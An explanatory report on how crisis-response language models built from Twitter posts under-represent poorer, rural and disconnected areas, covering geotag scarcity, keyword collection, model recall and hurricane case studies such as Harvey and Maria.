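# Geographic and demographic bias in the social media data behind crisis-response language models

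## How social media posts become a crisis-response model

During floods, earthquakes and storms, people use social media to report damage, ask for rescue, pass on warnings and offer help. A crisis-response language model filters, sorts or locates these posts for emergency managers, who have no time to read them all. Researchers build most of these models from English-language Twitter (now X) posts about past disasters. The people who wrote those posts, and the places they wrote from, are not a representative sample of the people and places that disasters hit. The result is geographic and demographic bias, in which a model, or a map drawn from its output, shows the needs of some areas and groups more fully than those of others.

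### From text messages to language models

*Tapping into Social Media in Crisis* (Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 355 papers, traces the use of social media in crisis response to the San Diego wildfires of 2007, when Twitter users posted local reports. After the Haitian earthquake of 2010, responders received more than 5,000 text messages an hour at the peak, over 80% of them in Haitian Kreyòl. Volunteers, many from the Haitian diaspora, sorted and located them with the help of early language software. Although these were not social media posts, they showed what such a system could do. During the Oklahoma tornadoes of 2013, the developers of the first Twitter classifier, a program that assigns each post to a category, used it to rate the severity of need. By 2016 the UN's humanitarian coordination office had used AIDR, an open-source platform that collects and classifies tweets,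 in the Nepal earthquake and Typhoon Hagupit, according to *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016).

*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) describes several changes in method. Early classifiers relied on features that researchers picked by hand, such as the presence of certain words. Neural networks then learned useful features from labelled posts. Next came models based on BERT, a Google language model that represents each word based on the words around it. One of them, VictimFinder, identified rescue requests from Hurricane Harvey. Another family, CrisisTransformers, was trained on more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from over 30 crises. Today's large language models take instructions in ordinary language, so a single model can sort a post, extract a place name and write a summary. Practice has moved more slowly than research. Only 26 of the papers that Lewis and colleagues reviewed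 describe applications to a real crisis.

### From a post to a responder's map

*Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (2014) divides the computer's work into filtering, classifying, ranking, aggregating, extracting and summarising. Before any of these steps, a person must have something to report, a working phone and a connection, and must want to post.

Most projects find posts through keyword collection, which means searching for chosen words, hashtags or phrases. Because hurricanes are forecast, a team can prepare its search terms in advance, as *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes. For Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the University of North Texas Libraries collected 7,041,866 tweets with terms such as #HurricaneHarvey and #HoustonFlood. A post saying only that water was coming up the stairs would not have matched those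 terms. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a framework that adapts the error categories of survey research to online data, points out that analysts can usually filter out irrelevant posts later, but can recover posts the search missed only by collecting again.

The post also needs a location. Some users attach a geotag, which gives exact coordinates or a named place, but most don't. *How do people describe locations during a natural disaster* (2020) counts 7,540 tweets with coordinates among the seven million Harvey tweets, about one in 930, and those came from all over the world. For posts without a geotag, software can try geoparsing, which means finding place names in the text and matching them to positions on a map. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) uses large language models to find the place names. A person may also write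 about a place other than where they are. *Big Crisis Data* (Castillo, 2016) gives the example of someone in a shelter who reports a bridge that collapsed ten miles down the road.

Annotators read and label a sample of the collected posts to create training data for the model. One label usually records whether the post is informative. Another gives the humanitarian category of what it reports, such as affected people, infrastructure damage or rescue. The sample is much smaller than the collection. For example, HumAID, a widely used dataset, contains about 77,000 labelled tweets from more than 24 million collected.

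In a new disaster, the trained model labels incoming posts, and software counts them by area or places them on a map. A responder uses that map to decide where to send a boat or a medical team. Even a correctly labelled post may give the responder little to act on. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) looked for six details (the place, the cause, hazards, access, what people needed and how many needed it) in 1,651 HumAID tweets that annotators had labelled as requests or urgent needs. No tweet stated more than four of the six, only 18 stated four, and 410 stated none.

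### CrisisSense-LLM

A system from Texas A&M University shows the modelling step in detail. In *CrisisSense-LLM*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to replace the usual separate classifiers with one model that assigns three labels at once. The figures here come from their preprint, and they published the journal version in May 2026.

The model takes the text of one tweet and a written instruction as input. It returns an event type from a list of 14 (such as hurricane, flood, shooting or disease), a true-or-false judgement of whether the tweet is useful for humanitarian aid, and a humanitarian category from a list of 16. For one tweet thanking a shipping company for carrying donations after Typhoon Haiyan, the correct labels are "hurricane", "true" and "donation and volunteering". None of the three labels gives a location, so mapping the tweets would require a geotag or a geoparsing step.

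Yin and colleagues started from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Base models like this learn to continue text and do not reliably carry out tasks. When given the classification instruction, the base version of Llama 2 produced irrelevant text, in one case computer code. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model further on pairs of instructions and correct answers. The team made these pairs from CrisisBench, a benchmark that merges eight earlier datasets of labelled crisis posts. Each tweet yielded four pairs, one for each of its three labels and one that asked for all three together. Training on the pairs adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct answers more probable.

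The team tuned the model in two ways. Full tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, so the new matrix is W′ = W + BA. B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. The best single version came from full tuning, after about a third of one pass through the training data. A majority vote among the eight best saved versions did slightly better.

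On a test set of 1,453 tweets, that vote got all three labels right for 63.8%. The chat version of Llama 2 without fine-tuning did so for 4.27%, but this gap somewhat overstates the new model's advantage because the untuned model mostly failed to answer in the required format. The fine-tuned versions were also sensitive to the prompt template. When the team put nearly the same instruction into a different template, the accuracy of the best LoRA version fell from 59.3% to 28.0%.

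Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026), published on 6 November, describes the system as under development and never deployed during an active disaster. The team plans to turn it into an AI agent that emergency professionals can question.

### Recall, precision and coverage

Jiang and Radenkovic (2026), in *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts*, trained a simple classifier on words and word pairs from the CrisisBench benchmark, and it labelled 82.8% of test posts correctly. However, about 59% of the posts in that benchmark are "not humanitarian". Success on this category raises the overall accuracy, which can obscure weaker results on the others.

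Two other measures, recall and precision, are more informative. Recall is the share of relevant posts in a dataset that a model finds. Precision is the share of the posts it flags that are relevant. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. When Jiang and Radenkovic averaged F1 over all 11 of their categories, counting each equally, the result was only 0.658.

CrisisSense-LLM's results vary just as widely by category. The table gives the recall and precision that Yin and colleagues report for six categories. The preprint doesn't give tweet counts, so those in the table are calculated from its recall, precision and accuracy figures and the size of the test set.

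| Humanitarian category | Tweets in test set | Tweets found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or needs | 71 | 62 | 0.873 | 0.816 |
| Donation and volunteering | 90 | 66 | 0.733 | 0.635 |
| Injured or dead people | 30 | 14 | 0.467 | 0.824 |
| Affected individual | 41 | 14 | 0.341 | 0.824 |
| Caution and advice | 34 | 8 | 0.235 | 0.615 |
| Infrastructure and utilities damage | 64 | 11 | 0.172 | 0.917 |

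When the model labels a tweet as infrastructure damage, it is nearly always right, but it misses more than four in five such tweets. A damage map based on its labels would therefore omit most of these tweets, regardless of who posted them. The counts are also so small that a few tweets either way would noticeably change the scores.

Models without fine-tuning tend to flag too many tweets as requests for help. Molek and colleagues ran seven small models on HumAID. One of them, Gemma 2, found 81.9% of the requests with a precision of 9.0%, so a responder would read about eleven flagged tweets for each real request. Qwen3, the best of the seven on most categories, reached an F1 of 0.394 on requests, against 0.844 for the fine-tuned CrisisSense-LLM. Fine-tuning probably accounts for part of the difference, though the tests used different tweets and lists of categories. *Evaluating Robustness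 of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* also found that most of six well-known large models struggled to identify urgent requests.

Recall counts only posts already in the dataset. Coverage is the share of all people in need whose need appears on the responder's map. A model can have perfect recall and poor coverage if most people in need never posted, or if the search missed their posts.

### Why the share of posts differs from the share of need

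According to Castillo, a geotagged message requires a person willing and able to post, a device, a network connection, and the ability and intention to include the geotag. Castillo argues that each condition adds its own bias. The disaster itself can prevent some of these conditions from being met. During the 2011 blackout in San Diego, only 17% of those who tried to update their Twitter status could do so without problems.

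Small differences at each step multiply. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 households in need, and that a household's need must pass four steps to enter the dataset: someone has a working phone and connection, someone posts, the search matches the post, and the post yields a usable location. If 90% of the remaining households pass each step in the first district and 70% do in the second, the dataset captures about 66% (0.9⁴) of households in the first and 24% (0.7⁴) in the second. The first district therefore supplies 73% of the posts, although it has only half of the need. If a model then finds requests with a recall of 0.873 in both districts, it detects 57% of the households in need in the first and 21% in the second. Responders see nearly three times as much need in the first district, even though the model's recall is the same in both.

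Posts from people who don't need help further distort estimates of need, because news, sympathy, thanks and jokes all add to a place's post count. Castillo cites a study of geotagged tweets in the United States that found some of the highest concentrations on the Las Vegas Strip, at several large airports and at Walt Disney World.

Coverage is hard to measure because a complete list of the people in need rarely exists. Researchers therefore compare posts with substitutes such as damage records, or with the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), a US government index that ranks areas by income, household, minority and housing measures linked to harm in disasters. The SVI indicates who is likely to suffer more if a disaster strikes, but it does not show where a particular flood went. If a poor district stayed dry, a low number of posts from it is not evidence of missed need.

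### Three things called bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for several faults in these systems. One is representation bias, a difference between a group's share of the data and its share of the affected population. For example, if 30% of the people affected by a flood live in rural areas and 5% of the collected posts come from there, rural residents are under-represented by 25 percentage points.

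A dataset can also record posts incorrectly. The software may put a post in the wrong town, or an annotator may misread dialect and label a plea for help as irrelevant. Such errors become a bias when they affect one group more often than another. Sen and colleagues distinguish these measurement errors from representation errors, which concern who is included, because a dataset can include everyone in the right proportion and still describe some of them wrongly.

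Unequal model accuracy means that a trained model performs worse for some groups than for others. For example, its recall may be lower for posts from one region or in one dialect. Auditors detect this by comparing results across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as income or ethnicity. Under-representation is a common cause, because a model learns less about groups with few examples. Proportional data does not rule out unequal accuracy. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, observe that a group making up 5% of the population will supply few examples even in a perfectly representative sample.

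The right remedy for a bias depends on its source. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and who fixes this by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same with a hiring model trained on human ratings of candidates, but it doesn't help because the new ratings are skewed in the same way as the old ones. In a crisis-response model, more posts from a neglected county would help if the model had seen too few of them, but not if annotators kept mislabelling them. Neither better labels nor a more accurate model would identify a household that never posted.

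## Who posts during a disaster, and which places fall silent

People hit by a disaster differ in which platforms they use, whether they post or only read, and whether they can still get online. Researchers study these differences by surveying households, or by counting posts from or about each area and comparing the counts with census and damage records. Most of the evidence comes from US hurricanes between 2012 and 2018, when X was still Twitter. The mix of people on the platform may have changed since then.

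### What households reported after three hurricanes

Dargin, Fan and Mostafavi (2021), in *Vulnerable populations and social media use in disasters*, surveyed 2,354 households after Hurricanes Harvey in Texas (2017), Michael in Florida (2018) and Florence in the Carolinas (2018). The respondents were adults who had not evacuated and had experienced service disruptions. The table shows how many used social media during the storm and which of three platforms they named, including Nextdoor, which connects neighbors by verified address. Each percentage is a share of all households surveyed after that storm.

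| Used during the storm | Harvey (1,075 households) | Michael (706) | Florence (573) | All (2,354) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any social media | 721 (67%) | 439 (62%) | 397 (69%) | 1,557 (66%) |
| Facebook | 406 (38%) | 267 (38%) | 234 (41%) | 907 (39%) |
| Nextdoor | 146 (14%) | 13 (2%) | 64 (11%) | 223 (9%) |
| Twitter | 126 (12%) | 15 (2%) | 42 (7%) | 183 (8%) |

Some of these percentages differ from the published ones. For Florence, Dargin and colleagues print 74% for any social media. They seem to have divided the 397 users by 537 households instead of 573, swapping two digits. They also report 397 white households and 397 urban households after Florence, so at least one of these counts may be a copying error. After Michael, 439 households said they had used social media, but the platform categories, including "other", account for at most 310 of them.

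Even allowing for missing answers, few households used Twitter, which supplies most of the training data for crisis-response models. About one in 13 named it, and only one in 47 did after Hurricane Michael. Facebook had five times as many users.

The published breakdown by race and income describes everyone surveyed, although its title refers to social media users. It shows that 60% of the Harvey households were white, but not what share of white or Black households used Twitter. Dargin and colleagues did test whether platform use varied between groups, using about 1,550 households, roughly the number that used social media. Income was associated with the use of Facebook and Nextdoor, but they found no significant association with Twitter. Education was associated only with Nextdoor, while health problems affecting mobility were associated with Twitter and Facebook. The whole survey included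 only 183 Twitter users, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in Twitter use.

Urban and rural households differed in their use of all three platforms. But every household in the Harvey sample counted as urban, so all of the roughly 440 rural households came from the other two storms. Twitter and Nextdoor use was also highest after Harvey. A simple comparison of urban and rural households therefore mixes the effect of where people lived with the effect of which storm hit them.

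Models that classify posts have no data from people who only read them. Dargin and colleagues found that most households used social media to gather information about the storm rather than share it. Vulnerable groups were less likely than others to report sharing information, except for households with a chronically ill member. Yet lower-income and minority households were more likely than their peers to look for various kinds of information there. They were also more likely to call the information unreliable, as were rural households. A count of users would therefore overstate how much these groups contribute to a dataset of posts.

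The survey missed anyone who was offline, because Dargin and colleagues recruited respondents through an online panel. They used census data to set quotas for age, race, income and health, but not for education, and 78% of the surveyed households had a member with a bachelor's degree or higher. The true share of affected households using social media was probably below 66%.

### Population and the number of posts

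In *Spatial biases in crowdsourced data*, Fan, Esparza and colleagues (2020) examined how many posts each place produces or attracts, which a survey can't show. They studied 84 Houston "super-neighborhoods" (city planning areas) during Harvey and 57 North Carolina cities during Florence. They collected two million tweets from users whose profile or geotag placed them in the study areas, then counted the tweets that named each place. For Houston, they also searched for main buildings and roads, such as the Galleria mall.

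The result measures attention to a place, which can come from people elsewhere. A neighborhood whose residents had lost their connections could still score highly if others in Houston were tweeting about it.

Fan and colleagues found that the number of tweets rose with population according to a power law, y ≈ x^β, where y is the number of tweets and x is the population. On logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope β. Tweets grow in proportion to population if β equals 1, and more slowly if β is below 1.

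For original tweets in Houston, β was 0.67, so an area with ten times the population would have about 4.7 (10^0.67) times as many tweets. If an area of 5,000 people had 30 original tweets, or 6 per 1,000 residents, an area of 50,000 would have about 140, or 2.8 per 1,000. The table shows the same calculation for each type of tweet.

| Type of tweet | Exponent, Houston | Total at 10 times the population | Tweets per head | Exponent, North Carolina |
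|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | × 4.7 | × 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Retweets | 0.91 | × 8.1 | × 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Replies | 0.60 | × 4.0 | × 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Quotes | 0.66 | × 4.6 | × 0.46 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.86 | × 7.2 | × 0.72 | 0.93 |

The average Houston neighborhood had about 100 original tweets and 375 retweets, so a map of all tweets largely shows how widely people repeated certain messages.

Fan and colleagues conclude that social media attention is biased toward populous areas and warn that responders may neglect sparsely populated ones. That warning applies to responders who compare areas by total tweets, but some of the extra attention reflects greater need, since populous areas also filed more damage claims. Responders who compare tweets per head would face the opposite problem, because small areas would appear to need more help than large ones with the same rate of damage. Sorting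 tweets by topic wouldn't remove the effect of population. Fan and colleagues used a BERT-based classifier and found a similar mix of topics in areas with high and low attention, so the number of rescue and donation tweets would also rise with population.

The power law is also of little use for describing the areas with the fewest tweets. Some areas in both samples had none, and because zero has no logarithm, a regression on logarithmic scales must either leave these areas out or adjust their counts.

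### Whether poorer areas attract fewer posts

Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant demographic differences between areas with more than 300 tweets and areas with fewer. They chose this cut-off to make the two groups similar in size. They compared the groups' averages for education, unemployment, language, minority population and median income, and concluded that attention is independent of these characteristics.

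The Houston figures are less reassuring than this conclusion. Low-attention areas had an average median income of $52,255 and a population that was 80.0% minority, compared with $63,459 and 71.2% in high-attention areas. Both differences are in the direction that a social disparity would produce. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a t statistic of about 1.9 for income and 1.8 for minority share, narrowly below the usual significance threshold of about 2.0 for 84 areas. In North Carolina, low-attention cities also had lower incomes, but they had a slightly smaller minority population.

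The study's design made a disparity harder to detect. A cut-off at 300 puts an area with 310 tweets in the same group as one with more than 3,000, which discards most of the variation. Fan and colleagues also removed areas without enough geotagged tweets, even though they had designed the study to avoid relying on geotags. If the removed areas were poorer than the rest, the test excluded some of the areas most likely to show a difference.

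Other researchers did find disparities. Fan and colleagues cite Xiao, Huang and Wu (2015), who found that socioeconomic factors were important predictors of the number of geotagged tweets in a census tract. *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared counties over three phases of the storm and found that those with more disaster-related Twitter use generally had better social and geographical conditions. *Are vulnerable communities digitally left behind in social responses to natural disasters?* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2019) looked for similar disparities during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. *Mind the Gaps* (Samuels, 2020), a dissertation on bias in crisis data, lists that study among those showing that vulnerable groups contribute less to social media during a hurricane.

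Samuels's dissertation contrasts most directly with Fan and colleagues because part of it covers the same city and storm. Samuels divided Houston into hexagonal cells of 5 km² and calculated the number of geolocated tweets per resident in each. The analysis covered 13 measures of vulnerability from the SVI, including poverty, unemployment, age, disability and limited English. These measures overlap heavily; for example, poor areas often have high unemployment. Samuels therefore used principal component regression, which combines the measures into a few uncorrelated components and uses those to predict the outcome.

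In the weeks before Harvey, vulnerability explained 9.7% of the variation in tweets per resident. It explained 33% on 25 August 2017, when Harvey first made landfall, and 41% on 27 August, the day of the worst flooding. Nearly all the vulnerability measures were associated with less tweeting on those days, and vulnerability was a better predictor than damage. The link between vulnerability and tweeting weakened only slowly over the following week.

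Samuels infers that the storm itself widened the gap. For example, people on low incomes often depend on free Wi-Fi at workplaces and cafés, which close during a storm. This is plausible, but Samuels did not measure who had lost a connection. If the explanation is right, an area's normal level of tweeting is a poor guide to how well its residents will be represented in a disaster.

Samuels also excluded the 59% of inhabited cells that had no Twitter activity in the weeks before the storm, which left 452 of 1,113. Of those, the analysis kept the 213 that contained at least one building with minor damage or worse. The finding therefore applies to damaged areas where some people already tweeted, and it can't show how much need went unreported in areas where nobody did.

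### How the choice of measure changes the result

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Fan and colleagues compared totals while Samuels compared rates. The Houston neighborhoods ranged in population from about 2,000 to 120,000, so size alone accounts for much of the difference in their totals. If two areas of 60,000 people had 10 and 6 tweets per 1,000 residents, their totals would be 600 and 360. Both exceed 300, so Fan and colleagues' test would put them in the same group, although the second area has 40% fewer tweets per head.

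The two studies also counted different tweets. Samuels counted tweets posted from a place, while Fan and colleagues counted tweets that named it, including those posted by outsiders. A poor neighborhood could therefore produce few tweets and still be named in as many as a richer one.

Which places post also depends on what the posts are about. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) examined requests for rescue on Twitter during Harvey. Most came from three neighborhoods in Houston and one in Port Arthur. The communities that sent requests mostly had lower elevations, heavier rainfall and more socially vulnerable residents than average. This is compatible with the finding that better-off counties had more disaster-related Twitter use in general, because the people who tweet about a storm and the people who need rescue are different groups. A cluster of requests from a vulnerable neighborhood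 also doesn't show that coverage there was good. If 200 households needed rescue and 20 tweeted, the neighborhood would stand out on the map even though 90% of the households in need were missing from the data.

Measures used in place of a list of people in need, such as flood depth and damage records, can also point to different places. *Disaster Impacts Surveillance from Social Media with Topic Modeling and Feature Extraction* mapped Harvey tweets about infrastructure per 10,000 residents of each county. The highest rates were around Corpus Christi, in Harris and Galveston Counties, and in Tyler County, northeast of Houston. Tweets with images were most frequent in Jefferson County, which includes Beaumont and Port Arthur. Across the counties, average flood depth and damage per resident had a correlation of −0.47, so counties with deeper flooding tended to have less damage per resident.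 A set of tweets that closely matched one measure would probably match the other poorly.

Chen, He and Zhou (2022), in *Investigation of social media representation bias in disasters*, propose a framework that makes these choices explicit. It has three steps:

1. Choose an appropriate benchmark, meaning the population that the posts should represent.
2. Model the sampling uncertainty, since a small set of posts can differ from the benchmark by chance.
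3. Estimate the representation bias for each racial or ethnic group, as a distribution of likely values and not a single number.

Whether a group appears over-represented or under-represented can depend on the population it is compared with. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a city's residents, 40% of those whose homes flooded and 25% of those who posted. The group is over-represented by 5 percentage points compared with all residents, but under-represented by 15 compared with flooded residents. Sampling uncertainty matters most when there are few posts. If 5 of 50 posts came from this group, its share would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. Because that range includes 20%, the posts would not be enough to show that the group was under-represented compared with all residents.

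Chen and colleagues applied the framework to posts about US public transit during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nationally, white people were over-represented and Asian people slightly so, while Hispanic and Black people were under-represented throughout the period. The size of the bias differed between California, New York, Texas and Florida. *Bridging the Urban Divide* (2026), a study of disaster sentiment across cities, cites what appears to be the same result as evidence about disaster-related Twitter discussions in general. A single case about transit is limited evidence for such a broad claim, since the pandemic lasted for months and left phone networks working, while a hurricane can cut off a neighborhood overnight.

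### How the size of the area changes the result

Results can change with the boundaries of the areas compared, which geographers call the "modifiable areal unit problem." Zou and colleagues compared whole counties, Fan and colleagues used Houston neighborhoods with an average of about 26,000 residents, and Samuels used cells of 5 km². A finding that better-off counties tweet more about a storm does not show that better-off people do, because a rich county can contain poor neighborhoods.

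Merging areas can also hide places that fall silent. Suppose a storm raises one neighborhood's tweets from 100 to 200 a day and cuts its neighbor's from 20 to 2. A map that combines them shows an increase from 120 to 202, which gives a responder no reason to check on the second neighborhood.

Samuels tested this effect by dividing Houston into hexagons of 12 sizes, from 0.25 to 80 km². As the cells grew, the share of cells with extremely low activity during Harvey fell, while the share with extremely high activity rose. The correlation between tweets per person and building damage strengthened, most sharply up to about 10 km². Larger cells gave a more reliable signal of damage but hid more of the places that had gone quiet.

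But many small cells contain no tweets to analyze. Samuels excluded any cell with no tweets before the storm or none during it. This removed 66% of Houston with 0.25 km² cells, 53% with 1 km² cells and 20% with 20 km² cells. The excluded cells included those where people had tweeted before the storm and then stopped completely, which are the most extreme cases of silence.

### Posting near the damage

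Damage gives people more to report, but it can also take away their means of reporting it. Kryvasheyeu and colleagues (2016) found strong evidence of the first effect during Hurricane Sandy. US metropolitan areas closer to the storm's path had more hurricane-related tweets, and tweets per head rose with damage per head. Findings like these encouraged researchers to treat a burst of posts as a sign of damage.

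Posting can surge across a metropolitan area while parts of it stay silent. Samuels cites Shelton and colleagues (2014), who found that half of the deaths from Sandy in New York occurred in an area that was relatively silent on social media. Samuels, Neda Mohammadi and John Taylor then used more than 1.1 million geolocated tweets to measure how common such silence was in nine cities hit by Harvey, Irma and Nate in 2017.

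The team divided the cities into nearly 7,000 cells of 10 km² and used six weeks of tweets to establish what was normal for each. Because people tweet less at 3 a.m. than at 5 p.m., and more at weekends, each cell had six baselines: three eight-hour periods on weekdays and the same three at weekends. The deviation from normal was

δ = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the number of tweets during the storm, μ is the normal average for that period and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number usually varies. If a cell normally has 12 tweets with a standard deviation of 4, and has only 2 during the storm, δ is −2.5.

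Tweet activity fell slightly in most cells during the storms, with the most common deviation around −0.2. It rose far above normal in a few, with a maximum deviation of 81.2. In Houston, total tweets peaked on 26 and 27 August, the same days that the largest number of cells fell below normal, so the citywide total showed only the increase.

### Drops in posting as a distress signal

The team then tested whether a drop could help detect damage. They ranked the cells by raw deviation and by absolute deviation. The raw ranking puts the largest increases at the top and the largest drops at the bottom, as a system that looks for bursts would. The absolute ranking ignores the sign, so a cell at −2.5 ranks as high as one at +2.5. They compared both rankings with the worst damage that the Federal Emergency Management Agency recorded for any building in each cell.

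The table gives the rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. An asterisk marks statistical significance. The day of worst damage was 27 August for Houston and Beaumont, and the day of landfall for the other cities.

| City | Absolute deviation, day before landfall | Absolute deviation, worst day | Raw deviation, worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 0.10* | 0.12* | 0.08* |
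| Beaumont | 0.00 | 0.25* | −0.07 |
| Florida Keys | 0.39* | 0.32* | −0.31* |
| Miami | 0.07 | 0.10* | −0.12* |
| Fort Myers | 0.14* | 0.15* | −0.14* |
| Tampa | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Jacksonville | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Biloxi | 0.08 | 0.18* | −0.17* |
| Mobile | 0.20* | 0.16* | −0.08 |

On the worst day, the absolute deviation in posting activity correlated positively and significantly with damage in seven of the nine cities. Samuels concludes that a sharp drop in posts is more likely to indicate damage than safety, and that systems that look only for bursts could direct help away from people who can no longer post.

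The raw deviation is more direct evidence of silence, because the absolute version mixes drops with bursts. In the Florida Keys, Miami, Fort Myers and Biloxi, the raw correlation was significantly negative, so more heavily damaged cells tended to have larger drops. In Houston it was slightly positive, so damaged cells tended to have more posts, and a single rule for interpreting silence would not have suited both Houston and the Keys.

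In the Keys, Fort Myers, Houston and Mobile, the correlation was already significant the day before landfall, when the storm had yet to do most of its damage. In the Keys and Mobile, it was higher that day than on the day of landfall. Damage can't explain a change in posting that came before it, but evacuation can, since people leave the most exposed areas first, and more than six million people evacuated before Irma. A drop in posts could therefore mean either that a neighborhood's residents had left or that they were stranded.

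Samuels acknowledges this problem and offers some evidence against it. The drops did not appear to follow county evacuation zones. Houston and Beaumont had no comprehensive evacuation order, and a mobile phone study found only about 5% fewer users on the Texas coast. Beaumont provides the strongest evidence for the distress signal, with no correlation on the day before landfall and a correlation of 0.25 on the worst day. But it is only one small city with few tweets even in normal times, and the correlation was significant only on that day.

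The correlations are also weak for practical use. Squaring 0.12 gives about 0.014, so changes in posting accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in the damage ranking in Houston. Even in Beaumont the figure was about 6%. A drop in posting could prompt a responder to check an area by phone or helicopter, but it would be a poor basis for deciding where to send a boat. The method also needs people who were posting beforehand, so a responder can learn nothing from a day without tweets in a rural area that normally has one a week.

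### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria reached Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and destroyed the island's electrical grid. *Local information sources received the most attention from Puerto Ricans* (Emery, Niles and colleagues, 2021) reports that 89% of cell phone towers were offline. Most of the island had no power for nearly two months, and an independent study that the Puerto Rican government accepts put the death toll at 2,975.

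Emery and colleagues found 93 accounts that had sent geolocated tweets from Puerto Rico on 20 or 21 September. By comparison, their sample of about 10% of all public tweets worldwide contained nearly five million in English and Spanish about the hurricane or Puerto Rico between 16 September and 15 October. Some of these were irrelevant, because the search terms included common words such as "maria". Tweets in both languages peaked on the day of landfall, just as residents were losing their connections. English tweets surged again after Donald Trump criticized the mayor of San Juan.

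A responder who judged need by the number of tweets about Maria would have been following a discussion mostly among people elsewhere. To get closer to the islanders, Emery and colleagues searched for accounts that had mentioned or retweeted any of the 93 already on their list, which extended it to 1,511. The added accounts included residents who had not shared their location, but also friends, relatives and others outside Puerto Rico.

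The blackout also made the drop-off method unusable. Samuels had planned to include Puerto Rico but discarded the data because an unusually high share of the tweets that seemed to come from the island after landfall had false locations. Samuels noted that the method can do little for an area in complete silence. At best, a map of drops would have shown that the whole island had gone quiet, but not which towns needed help first.

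Some residents got online in the first week by finding isolated spots with phone coverage, and they told one another about these spots in person or by battery-operated radio. Dozens of cars would stop at such a spot while their passengers stood outside holding up their phones. A geotagged request for help posted there would have led responders to the roadside instead of the home that needed them.

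## How a post is given a location, and whose posts are lost

A post can reach a responder's map only if it has a usable location. Software can take one from the post's exact coordinates, a tag naming the city it was sent from, the author's profile, or the text, and these often differ. Suppose a woman in Dallas tweets that her mother is trapped in a house on a named street in Port Arthur. The coordinates and the tag would both put the tweet in Dallas. If her profile still gives Austin, where she went to college, a map based on profiles would put the tweet there. Only the text gives her mother's location.

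| Source of location | How common | Usual precision | What it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact coordinates | 0.55% of tweets | About 10 meters at best | Where the author was, or a place the author picked |
| Named-place tag without coordinates | 1.76% of tweets | A city | Usually a place near the author |
| Home town in the profile | 30–40% of profiles | A city or larger | Where the author lives, used to live or feels attached to |
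| Place named in the text | About 6% of tweets | Anything from a country to a street address | What the author is writing about |

The first two rates come from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (Huang and Carley, 2019), and the other two from *Changes in Twitter geolocations* (Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues, 2021).

### How rare geotags are

Twitter left precise location sharing off by default, as *Identifying Data Noises, User Biases, and System Errors in Geo-tagged Twitter Messages* (2017) notes, so most users never shared their coordinates. Estimates of the share of tweets with a geotag differ, partly because some researchers count only coordinates, while others include named places. Some also include retweets, which can't have a geotag if made with the retweet button.

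The table compares five estimates. *Uncertainties in Geolocating Social Media Data for Disaster Research* (Mandal, Zou and colleagues, 2022) measures the rate in tweets collected for Hurricane Harvey. *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (Wong, Adams and Dunn, 2025) and *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets* (Malik, Lamba and colleagues, 2015) cite earlier estimates for tweets in general.

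| Source | Tweets counted | Share with a geotag |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, citing a 2013 paper | 113 million | 0.85% |
| Malik and colleagues, citing a 2013 paper | Twitter's full stream | 1.4% |
| Mandal and colleagues | 47 million from Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | 1.25% |
| Huang and Carley | 41.3 billion from 20 million users, published 2019 | 2.31% |
| Kruspe and colleagues | 25.8 million from 3–9 August 2021 | 0.06%, or 1–2% |

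The rate for 2021 is unclear. Kruspe and colleagues give 0.06% for their sample but 1–2% elsewhere in the paper, and their comparison with tweets that name a place implies about 0.2%. Even at the highest estimate in the table, more than 97% of tweets are left out.

Some researchers collect posts by location instead of by keyword, which can exclude whole towns. Wong and colleagues used a collection of geotagged tweets from within 50 km of 100 points across New Zealand. These areas contain 97.6% of the population, but they miss Kaikōura, a coastal town that gave its name to a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in 2016. The collection was built to study language, but a crisis dataset gathered this way would have the same gap.

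### Twitter's removal of precise geotags

On 18 June 2019, Twitter announced that it would stop letting people attach their exact coordinates to ordinary tweets. Its stated reason, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, was that most people did not use the feature. After protests from researchers and others, Twitter clarified that users could still tag a named place. University at Buffalo's *New paper on the removal of precise geotagging in tweets* lists two other options that remained: tagging a photo with a precise location, and posting through another app such as Instagram. Kruspe and colleagues looked for the photo option on an iPhone but could not find it.

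Benton (2019), in *Twitter is removing precise-location tagging on tweets*, called the change a small win for privacy and a small loss for journalists and researchers. Many of the coordinates had never come from a phone's GPS, which limited the loss. In Huang and Carley's data, 25% of the tweets with coordinates came from Instagram and 22% from Foursquare, an app for checking in at venues. Instagram users pick a place from a list, and the place can be anywhere in the world. Instagram then passes on a point inside that place. Precise coordinates may therefore mark the middle of a city that the user left a week earlier.

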